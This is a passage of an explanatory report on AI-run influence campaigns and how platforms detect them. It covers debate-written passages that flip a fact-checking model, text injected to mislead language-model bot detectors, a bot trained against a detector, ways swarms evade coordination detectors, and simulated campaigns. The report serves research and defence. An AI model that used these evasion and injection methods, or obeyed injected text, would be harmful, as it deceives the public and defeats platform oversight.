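The Tribunal may still be useful because it can abstain. It did so on almost half the claims, and 77–81% of the verdicts it did reach were correct. A platform could publish those verdicts with their quotations and have people check the remaining claims, although about one in five published verdicts would be wrong.

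### Errors that agents share or pass on

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. The small judge was right on 62% of claims. If its five readings had erred independently, at least three would have been right on about 72% of claims, or 215. The actual vote was right on 196, which suggests that the model tended to misread the same claims each time.

Using different models doesn't fully solve this. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. In their own experiment, an Auditor from another model family made the Tribunal's verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of the judge's. *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, however, reports that when most of a team started with a wrong answer, debate corrected it 63.7% of the time in mixed teams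 and 42.9% of the time in teams of identical models.

Models in a debate can also appear to weigh each other's arguments while rarely changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate 50 opinion questions in friendly, neutral or hostile tones. In the friendly debates, 71–96% of replies expressed strong agreement with the other side, compared with 10–19% in the hostile ones. Yet the models ended with their original answer in at least 92% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so models may change their answers more often on factual questions.

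Some errors come from an earlier agent. Aldahoul and Zaki's topic agent makes the search several times faster by limiting it to certain subjects, but for the multiple-choice questions, those subjects included the right one only 78% of the time. In the other cases, the detection agent would search the wrong part of the database and probably miss the matching headline. Errors can also arise at the last step. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, the untrained moderator in *Debating Truth* (2025) tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive, and further training corrected this.

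### Attacks on the checkers

Debate can also help an attacker. In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used debating models to write passages meant to make a fact-checking model reverse its verdict. With Qwen3-32B as the fact-checker, 98.8% of 800 attacks succeeded.

The researchers then repeated the test with a defence that looks for signs that inserted text has taken control of the model. It blocked none of another 800 attacks, and 98.3% succeeded. The passages were ordinary arguments and didn't need to take control of the model. Four smaller models gave the attacker's verdict in 88–100% of cases without a defence and in 84–100% with one of five defences.

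The fact-checker saw only the claim and the misleading passage. In an estimated 23.5% of trials with Qwen3-32B, it would have given the attacker's verdict even without the passage, though the attack succeeded in 99.0% of the remaining trials. A fact-checker that also saw the plant's lead readings would have had a reason to doubt a passage supporting the Marlbeck rumour. But *ADMIT* (2025) found that planted passages misled a fact-checking agent in 88–94% of cases even though it ran its own searches.

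Huang and colleagues attacked a single model, though they describe their results as exposing weaknesses in debate-based fact-checking. A team of models might catch more contradictions, or the same planted passage might mislead all of them. The Tribunal's software check would not prevent the second outcome, because it confirms only that a quotation appears in a source, not that the source is trustworthy. Wei and colleagues warn that systems that browse the web and coordinate several agents can carry an error through many steps.

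### Training a generator to avoid propaganda

A company can also try to stop its own generator from producing influence content. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models for propaganda articles on a range of subjects. They trained one classifier to recognise propaganda and six others that each looked for one rhetorical technique, sentence by sentence. The propaganda classifier flagged 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. Several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the request, though all the models tested are now old.

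The three models used more emotionally loaded language, exaggeration or minimisation, and flag-waving (appeals to national or group pride) than human propagandists did. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the humans did, and Mistral about twice as often. Llama and Mistral used less name-calling than the humans. The researchers left out a sixth technique, casting doubt, because its classifier agreed poorly with human annotators. The other classifiers also made mistakes, and one counted phrases such as "our state" as flag-waving even in a message of sympathy after an earthquake.

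Telling GPT-4o in advance not to write propaganda made no difference, and the classifier still flagged 99% of its articles. The researchers gave Llama further training in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only examples of plain articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of plain and propagandistic articles on the same subject and taught the model to prefer the plain one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combined both kinds of training. The researchers then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new subjects.

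| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The classifier also flagged 14.4% of the articles Llama wrote when asked for something other than propaganda, so ORPO brought the rate down to about that of the model's ordinary writing. Two people each read 50 of the ORPO articles. One considered 49 of them free of propaganda, and the other considered all 50 free of it.

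This protects only against operators who use the retrained model, and Llama's original version is still available to download. The training also targets a style of writing more than false claims. The Marlbeck post contains no name-calling, flag-waving or loaded language, so a model trained this way might still write it.

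## Tests of detecting AI-run accounts and coordinated networks

A detector that receives only the 21 words of the Marlbeck post has little information. The platform also has the account that published the post, a record of that account's other activity, and the other accounts spreading the same rumour.

### What an account reveals

*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) describes four kinds of evidence that account detectors have long used. Activity means how often and when an account posts. Metadata includes the account's age and its ratio of accounts followed to followers. Content covers signs such as repetitive posts. The network of followers can also reveal bots, which often formed tight groups and had few mutual connections. Early detectors applied fixed rules to these features, and later ones learned from labelled accounts.

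Classifiers can detect trolls more accurately from what accounts do than from what they write. Research listed by the Social Science Research Council tested classifiers on 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Those that modelled users' actions had a median macro-averaged F1 of 94.9% at separating trolls from ordinary users, compared with 91.2% for those that used the text, so better writing alone would not have hidden the trolls. The data end in 2018, before modern chatbots, so they can't show how an AI agent would behave.

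Published scores for bot detectors are often too high. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) attributes this to the common practice of comparing bots with randomly chosen users. Many bots post far more often than most people, so a detector can score well by counting posts. A harder test would compare bots with people who post just as often, and use data from a later election or a different platform.

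### Joining accounts into a network

Some behaviour is suspicious only when several accounts do it together. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, give the example of changing an account's name, which is normal for one user but unlikely to be a coincidence when several accounts swap names in rotation. Their method starts with a trace that independent users would rarely share, such as a link, an image or a posting time. It connects each account to its traces, joins pairs of accounts that have traces in common, and removes weak ties. The groups that remain are candidates for investigation. The method needs no labelled examples, but the researchers recommend that people inspect the results.

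Suppose three accounts in Marlbeck each publish ten posts in a week. Four of each account's posts link to the same four articles on an obscure website, and the accounts always share each article within five minutes of one another. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes detectors that count a shared link only if it falls within a short period like this. One way to measure the tie between two accounts is:

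Strength = number of matches / √(posts by one account × posts by the other)

Two of the operator's accounts, which match 4 times and publish 10 posts each, have a tie of 4/√(10 × 10) = 0.40. Two local news accounts that relay the same agencies match 30 times but publish 200 posts each, so their tie is only 0.15. Two neighbours who publish 20 and 5 posts and happen to share one story about a burst water main have a tie of 0.10. A cut-off of 0.30 leaves only the operator's three accounts. Without the division, the news accounts would look the most suspicious.

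If the operator's accounts instead share each article at random times within a six-hour period, two accounts' shares fall within five minutes of each other only about 3% of the time, so the tie between them nearly disappears. The platform could count any two shares within six hours as a match, but that also produces more matches between innocent accounts. The last row of the table assumes 90 matches for the news accounts and two for the neighbours.

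| Operator's timing and platform's window | Two operator accounts | Two news accounts | Two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts together, five-minute window | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Posts hours apart, five-minute window | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Posts hours apart, six-hour window | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

No cut-off in the last row isolates the operator's accounts. The operator could also drop the links and put the claim in the posts themselves. A detector that looks for identical text would find copied posts, but not posts that a language model has worded differently for each account. It would then have to compare meanings, which risks grouping the operator's accounts with those of residents who are worried about lead.

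### Varied wording and timing in real data

Researchers seldom know which real accounts are secretly coordinated, so in *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added invented campaigns to a collection of real Telegram messages. The collection contained 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, which broadcast to subscribers, and covered March to August 2025, during conflicts in the Middle East. The campaigns existed only in the researchers' files. Each had 5, 10 or 20 channels, and a language model wrote their posts. A typical campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and four that promoted a fictional story.

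The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating campaign channels from genuine ones.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUROC | Harder campaign | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded, distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims, no names | 0.74–0.80 |
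| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, vague claims | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector of shared links also went from perfect to useless when the campaign stopped using links. An operator with a language model can easily reword posts, delay them and omit links, so these three signals offer little protection against operators who try to evade detection.

Comparing meanings worked much better. The detector gave English and Russian translations of the same post similar representations, so it found campaigns that mixed the two languages as easily as those in one. It began to fail only when each channel cut its campaign posts from four a day to one. At that rate, AUROC was still 0.94 for reworded posts and 0.87 when each channel restated the claim in its own voice, but an analyst checking the ten highest-scoring channels would have found an average of one campaign channel in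 the first case and 0.3 in the second.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of a quiet campaign but also flag more genuine channels. To find eight of the ten campaign channels that used their own voices, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the genuine ones, or about 30 channels. It wrongly flagged 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. This pattern depended on the method, since the detector that compared wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war. In general, channels that relay the same sources as their neighbours were the most likely to be mistaken for part of a campaign.

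These campaigns followed a fixed plan and didn't react to detection. They also used new channels with only two weeks of posts, whereas a patient operator might use older accounts. But the researchers tested each signal separately, and a platform can combine them. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes doing this either by merging the evidence into one network or by keeping a separate layer for each kind of behaviour.

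Some real networks still use the crude methods. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found pairs of accounts similar enough to keep by comparing reposts and repeated wording, including templates that several accounts had copied, but found none by comparing links, hashtags or images. Accounts run by AI can be just as conspicuous. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found coordinated campaigns that published thousands of posts within minutes on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Such studies would be less likely to detect networks that reword their posts and spread them out, so they can't show how common those networks are.

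### A bot and a detector that train together

*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied co-training to whole accounts, mainly to make simulated social media users more realistic. Its generator, EvoBot, writes tweets to suit a given account. It uses Llama 2, which is now several generations old.

EvoBot first learned from real people's tweets, along with summaries of each person's profile and of the accounts around them. Then, in each of four rounds, it wrote several sets of tweets for bot accounts from a Twitter dataset. The detector estimated how likely each account was to be human with each set of tweets, and the researchers used direct preference optimisation to train EvoBot to prefer the highest-scoring set to the lowest. They then replaced all the bots' tweets with EvoBot's latest output and trained a new classifier.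 The detector averaged the classifiers from every round, and it also used profile details and the network of followers, which EvoBot couldn't change.

| Test | F1 before co-training | F1 after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest detector against newest EvoBot | 0.851 | 0.550 |
| Detector on the dataset's original bots | 0.424 | 0.561 |
| Detector on TwiBot-20, another dataset | 0.237 | 0.343 |
| Detector on Cresci-15, an older dataset | 0.148 | 0.285 |

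Both sides improved, but EvoBot gained more in their direct contest. F1 hardly changed between the third and fourth rounds, which Kong and colleagues take as a sign of converging training. EvoBot's style also moved closer to people's. The original Llama model used hashtags in 69.5% of its tweets, the final EvoBot in 14.9%, and people in 18.6%. EvoBot's tweets were still nearly twice as long as people's, averaging 176 characters against 94.

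The detector improved on other datasets, but its accuracy stayed close to or below chance. It rose from 49.8% to 52.5% on TwiBot-20 and from 37.1% to 43.7% on Cresci-15. The scoring is also odd, because the paper reports 22.4% accuracy for randomly assigned labels, when random guessing should give about 50%.

The detector's F1 on the original bots was 0.561, but it fell to 0.457 when the detector relied only on its newest classifier. Keeping the classifiers from earlier rounds therefore helped it recognise older kinds of bot. The 2026 RADAR system, which was trained each round on the newest fakes, may have lost this ability. Removing the follower network lowered F1 to 0.432, so part of the detector's performance came from evidence that better writing can't change.

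### Judging an account by all its posts

Trokhymovych and colleagues trained their detectors on imitations of particular people. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. For each message, they gave a language model a description of the user and the conversation up to that point, and the model wrote what the user might have said. In half of the set-ups, the model also received examples of how the user had replied in similar conversations. Two generators produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages. The researchers roughly matched the lengths and removed giveaways such as long dashes that the user didn't normally type.

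The study's best detector had an AUROC of 0.969 for single messages when tested on users it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.681 for Fast-DetectGPT. Imitation was harder to detect when the generator was larger or had seen the user's earlier replies, and when messages were under 50 characters. The same detector's AUROC was only 0.733 in Chinese.

The researchers then used Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter accounts in which the AI-run bots had published posts revealing that they were AI. The table shows the results for a detector built on a multilingual version of BERT.

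| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single messages, researchers' own data | 0.961 |
| Single messages, Fox8-23 | 0.720 |
| Whole accounts, Fox8-23 | 0.989 |

To score a whole account, the detector averaged the scores of its messages. With 20 messages per account, it reached an AUROC of about 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves and the messages were independent, 20 messages should have given about 0.995. The actual figure is what ten independent messages would give, which fits the earlier point that posts from one account are repetitive. The study doesn't report recall at a fixed false positive rate, but under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.97 means catching about 63% of bots while wrongly flagging 1% of people.

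This is the most encouraging result for detectors that use only text, but the test was easy. The Fox8-23 bots date from 2023 and were run so carelessly that they exposed themselves. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may struggle with more advanced bots. They also advise against using the scores for automatic bans, because the detectors can mistake real people for bots.

### Attacks on detectors that are language models

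A platform could also give an account's profile and posts to a general language model and ask whether the account is a bot. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) tested three small open models on 1,000 bots and 1,000 real users from TwiBot-20. Llama 3 classified 90.8% of the accounts correctly and Gemma 89.3%. Mistral detected only 4.5% of the bots.

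The researchers attacked these detectors in two ways, one of which was to rewrite the bot's tweets to seem more legitimate. The most damaging kind of rewriting lowered accuracy to 81.0% for Llama and 57.3% for Gemma. Mistral wrote the most effective rewrites, although it was the worst detector.

The other attack added text meant for the model instead of human readers, to change its classification or stop it from giving one. This reduced accuracy much more. Llama's accuracy fell to 42.1% in the worst case, so the "48%" reduction in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. Half of the accounts were human, and Llama had correctly classified 82.3% of those before the attack. If that rate didn't change, Llama caught only about 2% of the bots in the worst case. This attack wouldn't work on a detector that only counts posts per hour, because it doesn't read the text, which is a reason not to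 rely on a language model alone.

LSABRE, the researchers' defence, uses several models, some of which vote on whether an account's content contains signs of manipulation. If the vote indicates that it does, the system adds warnings to the detector's instructions before the detector classifies the account.

| | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma, no attack | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
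| Llama and Gemma, under attack | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| LSABRE, under attack | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

LSABRE recovered most of the lost recall. Its 13% false positive rate would be too high for deciding which accounts to remove, though Orenstein and Birman describe it as low. If 1% of a million accounts were bots, LSABRE would flag 8,550 bots and about 129,000 human accounts, so only one flag in 16 would be correct.

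The abstract also says that LSABRE withstands "strong adaptive adversarial attacks". The attackers had no access to the inside of the detector, which is realistic, but they made only one attempt per account and didn't revise it after seeing LSABRE's response. The researchers tested the defences only against the simplest kind of rewriting and the added instructions. They also chose LSABRE's components based on how well those components had performed against these attacks. LSABRE's 86% is therefore evidence of resistance to known attacks, and an adaptive attacker might do better. Even without an attack, accuracy fell by 6 points for Llama and 10 for Gemma when the researchers repeated the original test six months later.

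### The argument about swarms

None of these experiments involved a large group of accounts that changed its behaviour in response to the platform. Schroeder and colleagues argue that malicious AI swarms will do this. They define a swarm by five properties:

- Its agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies.
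- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues think a swarm can already defeat detectors that look for similarity by giving each account its own voice and timetable, and that it can also try many versions of a message and spread the ones that succeed. They expect attackers to go further and train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements, which often involve sudden bursts of similar activity.

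Schroeder and colleagues' argument, published in *Science* in January 2026, is a forecast, and the paper doesn't test a swarm against a detector. The Telegram experiment supports the argument for detection based on copied text, links and timing. Comparing the meanings of posts still exposed every campaign that posted its message four times a day, however much the channels varied their voices, but those channels didn't learn or adapt.

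Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, separate such cases with a ladder of four levels:

1. AI-assisted content production, in which people use models to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Coordinated synthetic personas, in which many accounts have distinct identities but people still direct most of what they do.
3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigns, in which agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
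4. Goal-revising swarms, in which agents also change their intermediate objectives and divide up the work among themselves.

The Telegram campaigns resemble the second level. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues call the fourth level speculative and find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come sooner, in which AI provides volume and translation and people provide judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts. These could be harder to detect in some ways than a pure swarm, because a real person who rewords a supplied message may leave few signs of machine writing and may have ten years of genuine posts.

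Models write less convincingly in many African languages because they lack data. This limits automated campaigns in those languages, but the lack of data also weakens detectors and automated fact-checking.

Schroeder and colleagues still recommend detection. They first propose that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits. They also suggest that users should be able to label or hide posts that probably come from swarms, and that researchers should test detectors against simulated swarms. They further propose stronger proof that an account belongs to a person, and an international network of researchers to share evidence. Each proposal has drawbacks. Proof of identity could endanger dissidents who need anonymity, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and a swarm could send false reports about its opponents. In BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten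 democracy* (2026), Schroeder describes the goal as making manipulation too expensive to be profitable.

### What a swarm can't easily vary

An operator can vary the wording of a swarm's posts, but the posts still have to deliver the campaign's message. If the operator evades detection by cutting each account's campaign posts from four a day to one, maintaining the campaign's output would take four times as many accounts.

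AI-run accounts may also fall into recognisable patterns unless somebody prevents it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents reproduced the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. Swarms might learn to suppress these patterns, as some human-run networks have. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies of coordinated accounts that adjusted their posting intervals and language to blend in. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports that pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X are behaving more like people.

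Infrastructure is harder to vary than style. Accounts that send readers to the operator's websites have to give those sites' addresses somewhere, and *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) used shared web addresses to connect accounts on different platforms. A swarm by definition operates on several platforms, which can give investigators more to compare. Reusing accounts or names also leaves traces that can connect accounts without any analysis of their writing style. Pacheco and colleagues found six Twitter accounts that took turns using seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and that seemed to be raising money from both sides.

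Private companies sell fake engagement and whole influence campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues propose disrupting that market and denying advertising revenue to content that swarms spread. They also mention a symbolic subscription fee. A charge of $1 a month would be trivial for one Marlbeck resident but would cost the operator of 10,000 accounts $10,000 a month. That might deter a commercial spammer, but a government might be willing to pay it.

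These traces don't always distinguish an operation from a sincere movement, and telling the two apart may become harder if more people write with AI. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis had language models play the genuine channels too, those channels' posts were about 40 times more similar in meaning than posts from real channels, and every coordination detector failed. In the same simulation, some genuine channels repeated the campaign's story after encountering it, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign. Distinguishing accounts that were persuaded by a campaign from those running it requires evidence of who started the story and how the accounts behaved before it appeared.

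Platforms hold much of that evidence, including login addresses, devices and payment records, and outside researchers usually can't obtain it. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that platforms are also restricting access to account data that researchers could once collect. The published tests therefore mostly measure detection from public posts, the part of an operation that a language model can change most easily.

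## Simulated platforms and war games

Researchers who want to study whole campaigns have limited access to platform data, and they may not run a live campaign on the public as an experiment. Olejnik and colleagues add that the available data come in fragments from different platforms, and that the important signals may become clear only after a campaign is over. Some researchers therefore build their own platform, fill it with simulated users and release a campaign there. They know which accounts belong to the operator, can log who sees what, and can rerun the same month without the campaign. But formulas or language models generate the users' reactions, so the quality of the results depends on how closely those reactions match real people's.

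### Red, blue and the people in between

Many of these simulations use roles from military and cybersecurity exercises. A red agent spreads misinformation, a blue agent counters it, and green agents represent the public. *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (Nasim, Gilani and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for building such games. Red and blue are language models that take turns broadcasting a message to the whole population, and each message has a "potency" score that affects how much it sways people. Blue has a limited budget, and stronger messages use more of it. Red can send any number of messages but is penalized for very strong ones, especially among people who already side with blue.

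The green agents in this design don't read anything. Each one is a number between 0 and 1, its opinion, and it changes through the broadcasts and through contact with its neighbours in the network. Two neighbours influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a threshold, ε. A second setting, μ, determines how far they move:

New opinion = old opinion + μ × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion)

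Suppose 0 means that a Marlbeck resident rejects the rumour about lead and 1 means that the resident fully believes it, with the threshold ε at 0.30 and μ at 0.25. Ann is at 0.40 and Bill at 0.60. They differ by 0.20, which is under the threshold, so Ann moves to 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.45 and Bill moves to 0.55. Bill then talks to Carol, who is at 0.95. They differ by 0.40, which is over the threshold, so neither moves. A neighbour at 0.75 could draw Carol down to 0.90, but under this rule a sceptic can't change a firm believer's mind directly.

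In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) ran a version of this game for 100 rounds with 50 green agents. Blue started with 20 supporters and red with 10, and the other 20 agents were neutral. After each round, each side learned how many followers it had gained or lost and could revise its next message. The table gives the final support at three thresholds on an opinion scale from −1 to 1.

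| Threshold | Blue's support | Red's support | Blue's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| 0.7 | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 50% | 38% | 12 points |

Blue finished ahead every time, but only because of its head start, since red always won more new supporters. In other games, the researchers made blue's messages 20% more potent for the first 20 rounds. Blue's support then peaked at 52%, one person more than half of the population of 50. The extra effort drained the budget so fast that the researchers stopped these games after 50 rounds.

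It would be unwise to base a strategy on these figures. The game depends heavily on message potency, but when two judge models scored the same messages, their agreement averaged between 0.085 and 0.625 in different set-ups, where 1 is perfect. The formula in the paper also has its subtraction the wrong way round, so neighbours close enough to influence each other move further apart. This may be a misprint, but the usual rule lets more people converge as the threshold rises, whereas Qasmi and colleagues report that polarisation rose with it, until nearly 90% of the population belonged to one camp or the other. If their program used the formula as printed, the error alone would have produced much of that division.

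### Spending early or late

Blue's budget problem raises the question of whether a defender should answer a rumour at once or save its effort for later. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) tested this with green agents that do read. Each of the 30 agents was a language model with a persona and a written opinion. In every round, it read the opinions of the agents it followed, usually four, and any campaign message addressed to it, then rewrote its own opinion. Another model later scored each opinion from −1 (rejects the claim) to 1 (accepts it).

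One campaign model argued for a claim and another argued against it. Each could send up to 250 messages over 25 rounds, one reader at a time, and neither sent any in the eight rounds that followed. In the timing test, the claim was that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions, and each model sent its messages early, late or evenly.

The supporting campaign gained most, 0.15 points on the scale, when it spent early and its opponent spent late. It gained only 0.06 when both spent early and 0.03 when both spent late. It therefore did best by speaking while its opponent was silent, whereas the opponent generally did best by speaking at the same time. For any pair of schedules, one side could have done better by switching, so the contest had no pure-strategy equilibrium. This result held in 81% of the researchers' resamples of the data.

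Nasim and Fay then replayed the contest with the same networks, starting attitudes and deliveries, but with numerical agents that followed a threshold rule. This time every resample had a stable outcome, in which both sides spent late. The advice to a defender therefore depends on which kind of simulated person is more realistic. The numerical version favours holding back the note about Marlbeck's lead readings to have the last word, while the language-model version favours publishing it while the rumour is circulating. Each combination of schedules was run only 8 or 16 times, and both sides had to fix their schedules in advance, which real defenders don't have to do.

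### Campaign agents that find their own teammates

Red is a single voice in these games, but a real operation uses many accounts. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied how much campaign agents would coordinate if nobody told them how. Their simulated platform had 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election. Half of the ordinary agents shared the campaign's politics and half opposed it. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start.

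The researchers tested the campaign agents in three settings, with three 50-step runs in each. In the first, the agents knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they met privately every five steps to review their results and propose tactics, and a separate model merged the proposals into a shared plan.

| | Goal only | Teammates' identities | Group planning |
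|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Comments that went to teammates' posts | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Possible links between teammates in use | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

When agents learned who their teammates were, the share of their re-shares that stayed within the team rose by 14 percentage points, and the share of their comments by 15. Planning meetings barely raised either share further, though they made the agents more likely to promote the same posts. An operator could therefore get most of the coordination just by giving the agents a list of their teammates.

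In the first column, before anyone had identified the team, 82% of agents' re-shares were of teammates' posts. If agents had re-shared posts from the other 49 accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%. The secret hashtag probably helped, since an agent looking for posts that served its goal would have found mostly its teammates' posts. With three runs per setting, the researchers did not test the differences in the first three rows for statistical significance, but the results varied little from run to run.

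Better coordination brought the campaign more re-shares but not a broader audience. Ordinary agents commented on its posts equally often in all three settings, and better coordination did not spread engagement more evenly among them. Most ordinary agents who agreed with the campaign's politics adopted the hashtag after seeing it in ten or fewer posts, while opponents needed to see it in many more.

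The platform had no defenders, and the campaign agents had no reason to hide. Their posts averaged 0.89 to 0.91 in similarity of meaning, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents, and the planning meetings produced advice to use shared key phrases. A detector that compares meanings would have had plenty of evidence. The experiment shows that agents can organise themselves, but a malicious AI swarm that varied its voices to avoid detection would also have to avoid these agents' tendency to post similar messages and reuse key phrases.

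### A whole campaign with a control group

IO Factory, which Olejnik and colleagues presented in August 2026, simulates a campaign from its first research to its final assessment. It divides the work into ten phases:

1. Reconnaissance: operators study the population.
2. Narrative design: they draft the campaign's messages.
3. Infrastructure: they set up accounts and gain a place in the network.
4. Content production: the first campaign posts appear.
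5. Laundering: accounts relay the material, which puts distance between it and its source.
6. Integration: operators bring it into ordinary users' conversations.
7. Amplification: they repeat and spread it.
8. Absorption: they step back while it circulates.
9. Adaptation: a manager model reviews progress and may send the campaign back to an earlier phase.
10. Evaluation: the system measures the outcome.

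The manager sends private guidance to the operators but never posts. The operators are language models with public accounts, and software checks that each action they propose is allowed in the current phase.

Olejnik and colleagues use "directional lift" to mean the difference between matched runs with and without operators, counting movement towards the campaign's goal as positive. Suppose a campaign wants to lower trust in Marlbeck's water company, which starts at 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. If trust falls by 0.5 in the run with operators and by 0.2 in the run without them, the lift is 0.3.

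The main experiments had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and the researchers ran each one as 13 matched pairs. One campaign promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, with lifts of 0.130 and 0.132. A campaign against trust in public institutions had a lift of 0.336. These effects are small on a ten-point scale but consistent, and chance alone would rarely produce them. A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could handle that many agents, but it added no evidence about influence.

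The amount of public discussion did not correspond to a campaign's lift. By the end, about 3% of the civilians' measured posts concerned trust in Russia, 1% concerned eating insects, and 43% concerned public institutions, although the first two campaigns had nearly equal lifts. An analyst who judged the campaigns by how much people talked about them would have ranked those two wrongly.

The rule for changing beliefs makes clear why lift, as the researchers warn, does not estimate persuasion in the real world. The judging model rates a post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness and gives its confidence. If the post is relevant, the civilian's belief moves by:

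Persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × a weight for repetition × update rate × the judge's confidence

With values of 0.6, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.8, the belief moves by 0.024 points. The researchers chose the update rate of 0.1. If they had chosen 0.2, the same post would have moved the same civilian's belief by 0.048. The size of the lift therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured in people. Comparisons within the simulation, such as between two campaigns that use the same settings, are safer.

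The judge is another weak point. In the main runs, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, both wrote and judged the posts, and a model may rate its own style of argument as more persuasive. Olejnik's *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) had already combined the two jobs in an automated pipeline, with a model instead of human raters scoring the political personas' messages. When the personas had to answer counter-arguments, they kept to their ideology more firmly and produced more extreme content. A responder that argues with suspect accounts could therefore make their output more extreme.

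An operator could use the same setup to discard weak drafts before publishing. But the score is only a model's rating of the text, so an operator who relied on it could end up with posts that score well but have little effect on readers.

IO Factory's published runs contain no opposing side. Olejnik and colleagues list counter-campaigns, moderation and attempts to prepare the public in advance as future work.

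### Students against a simulated electorate

*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes Capture the Narrative, a four-week war game that the University of New South Wales (UNSW) ran in 2025. Student teams built bots to influence a presidential election in the fictional Republic of Kingston. The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens that used language models to read, post and react on a platform called Legit Social. Each citizen had a profile of 40 attributes, and a probabilistic rule determined whether its views changed after each interaction. Seven more characters, including the candidates and journalists, could carry stories between the platform and simulated news sites.

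The organisers assigned alternate teams to the left-leaning candidate, Victor Hawthorne, and the right-leaning one, Marina Castillo. Each team could run one account by hand and up to 40 bots, none of which could vote. The bots wrote 7,068,206 posts. Vassar and colleagues put this at about 60% of the platform's content, while Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative* (2026), an article by the same organisers, gives "more than 60%".

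Hawthorne won with 51.28% of the vote. According to UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025), the organisers then reran the election without the bots' posts, and Castillo won with 50.5%. Hawthorne's share therefore fell to 49.5%. The organisers report the 1.78-point difference as the swing, which is about 71 people among 4,000 voters.

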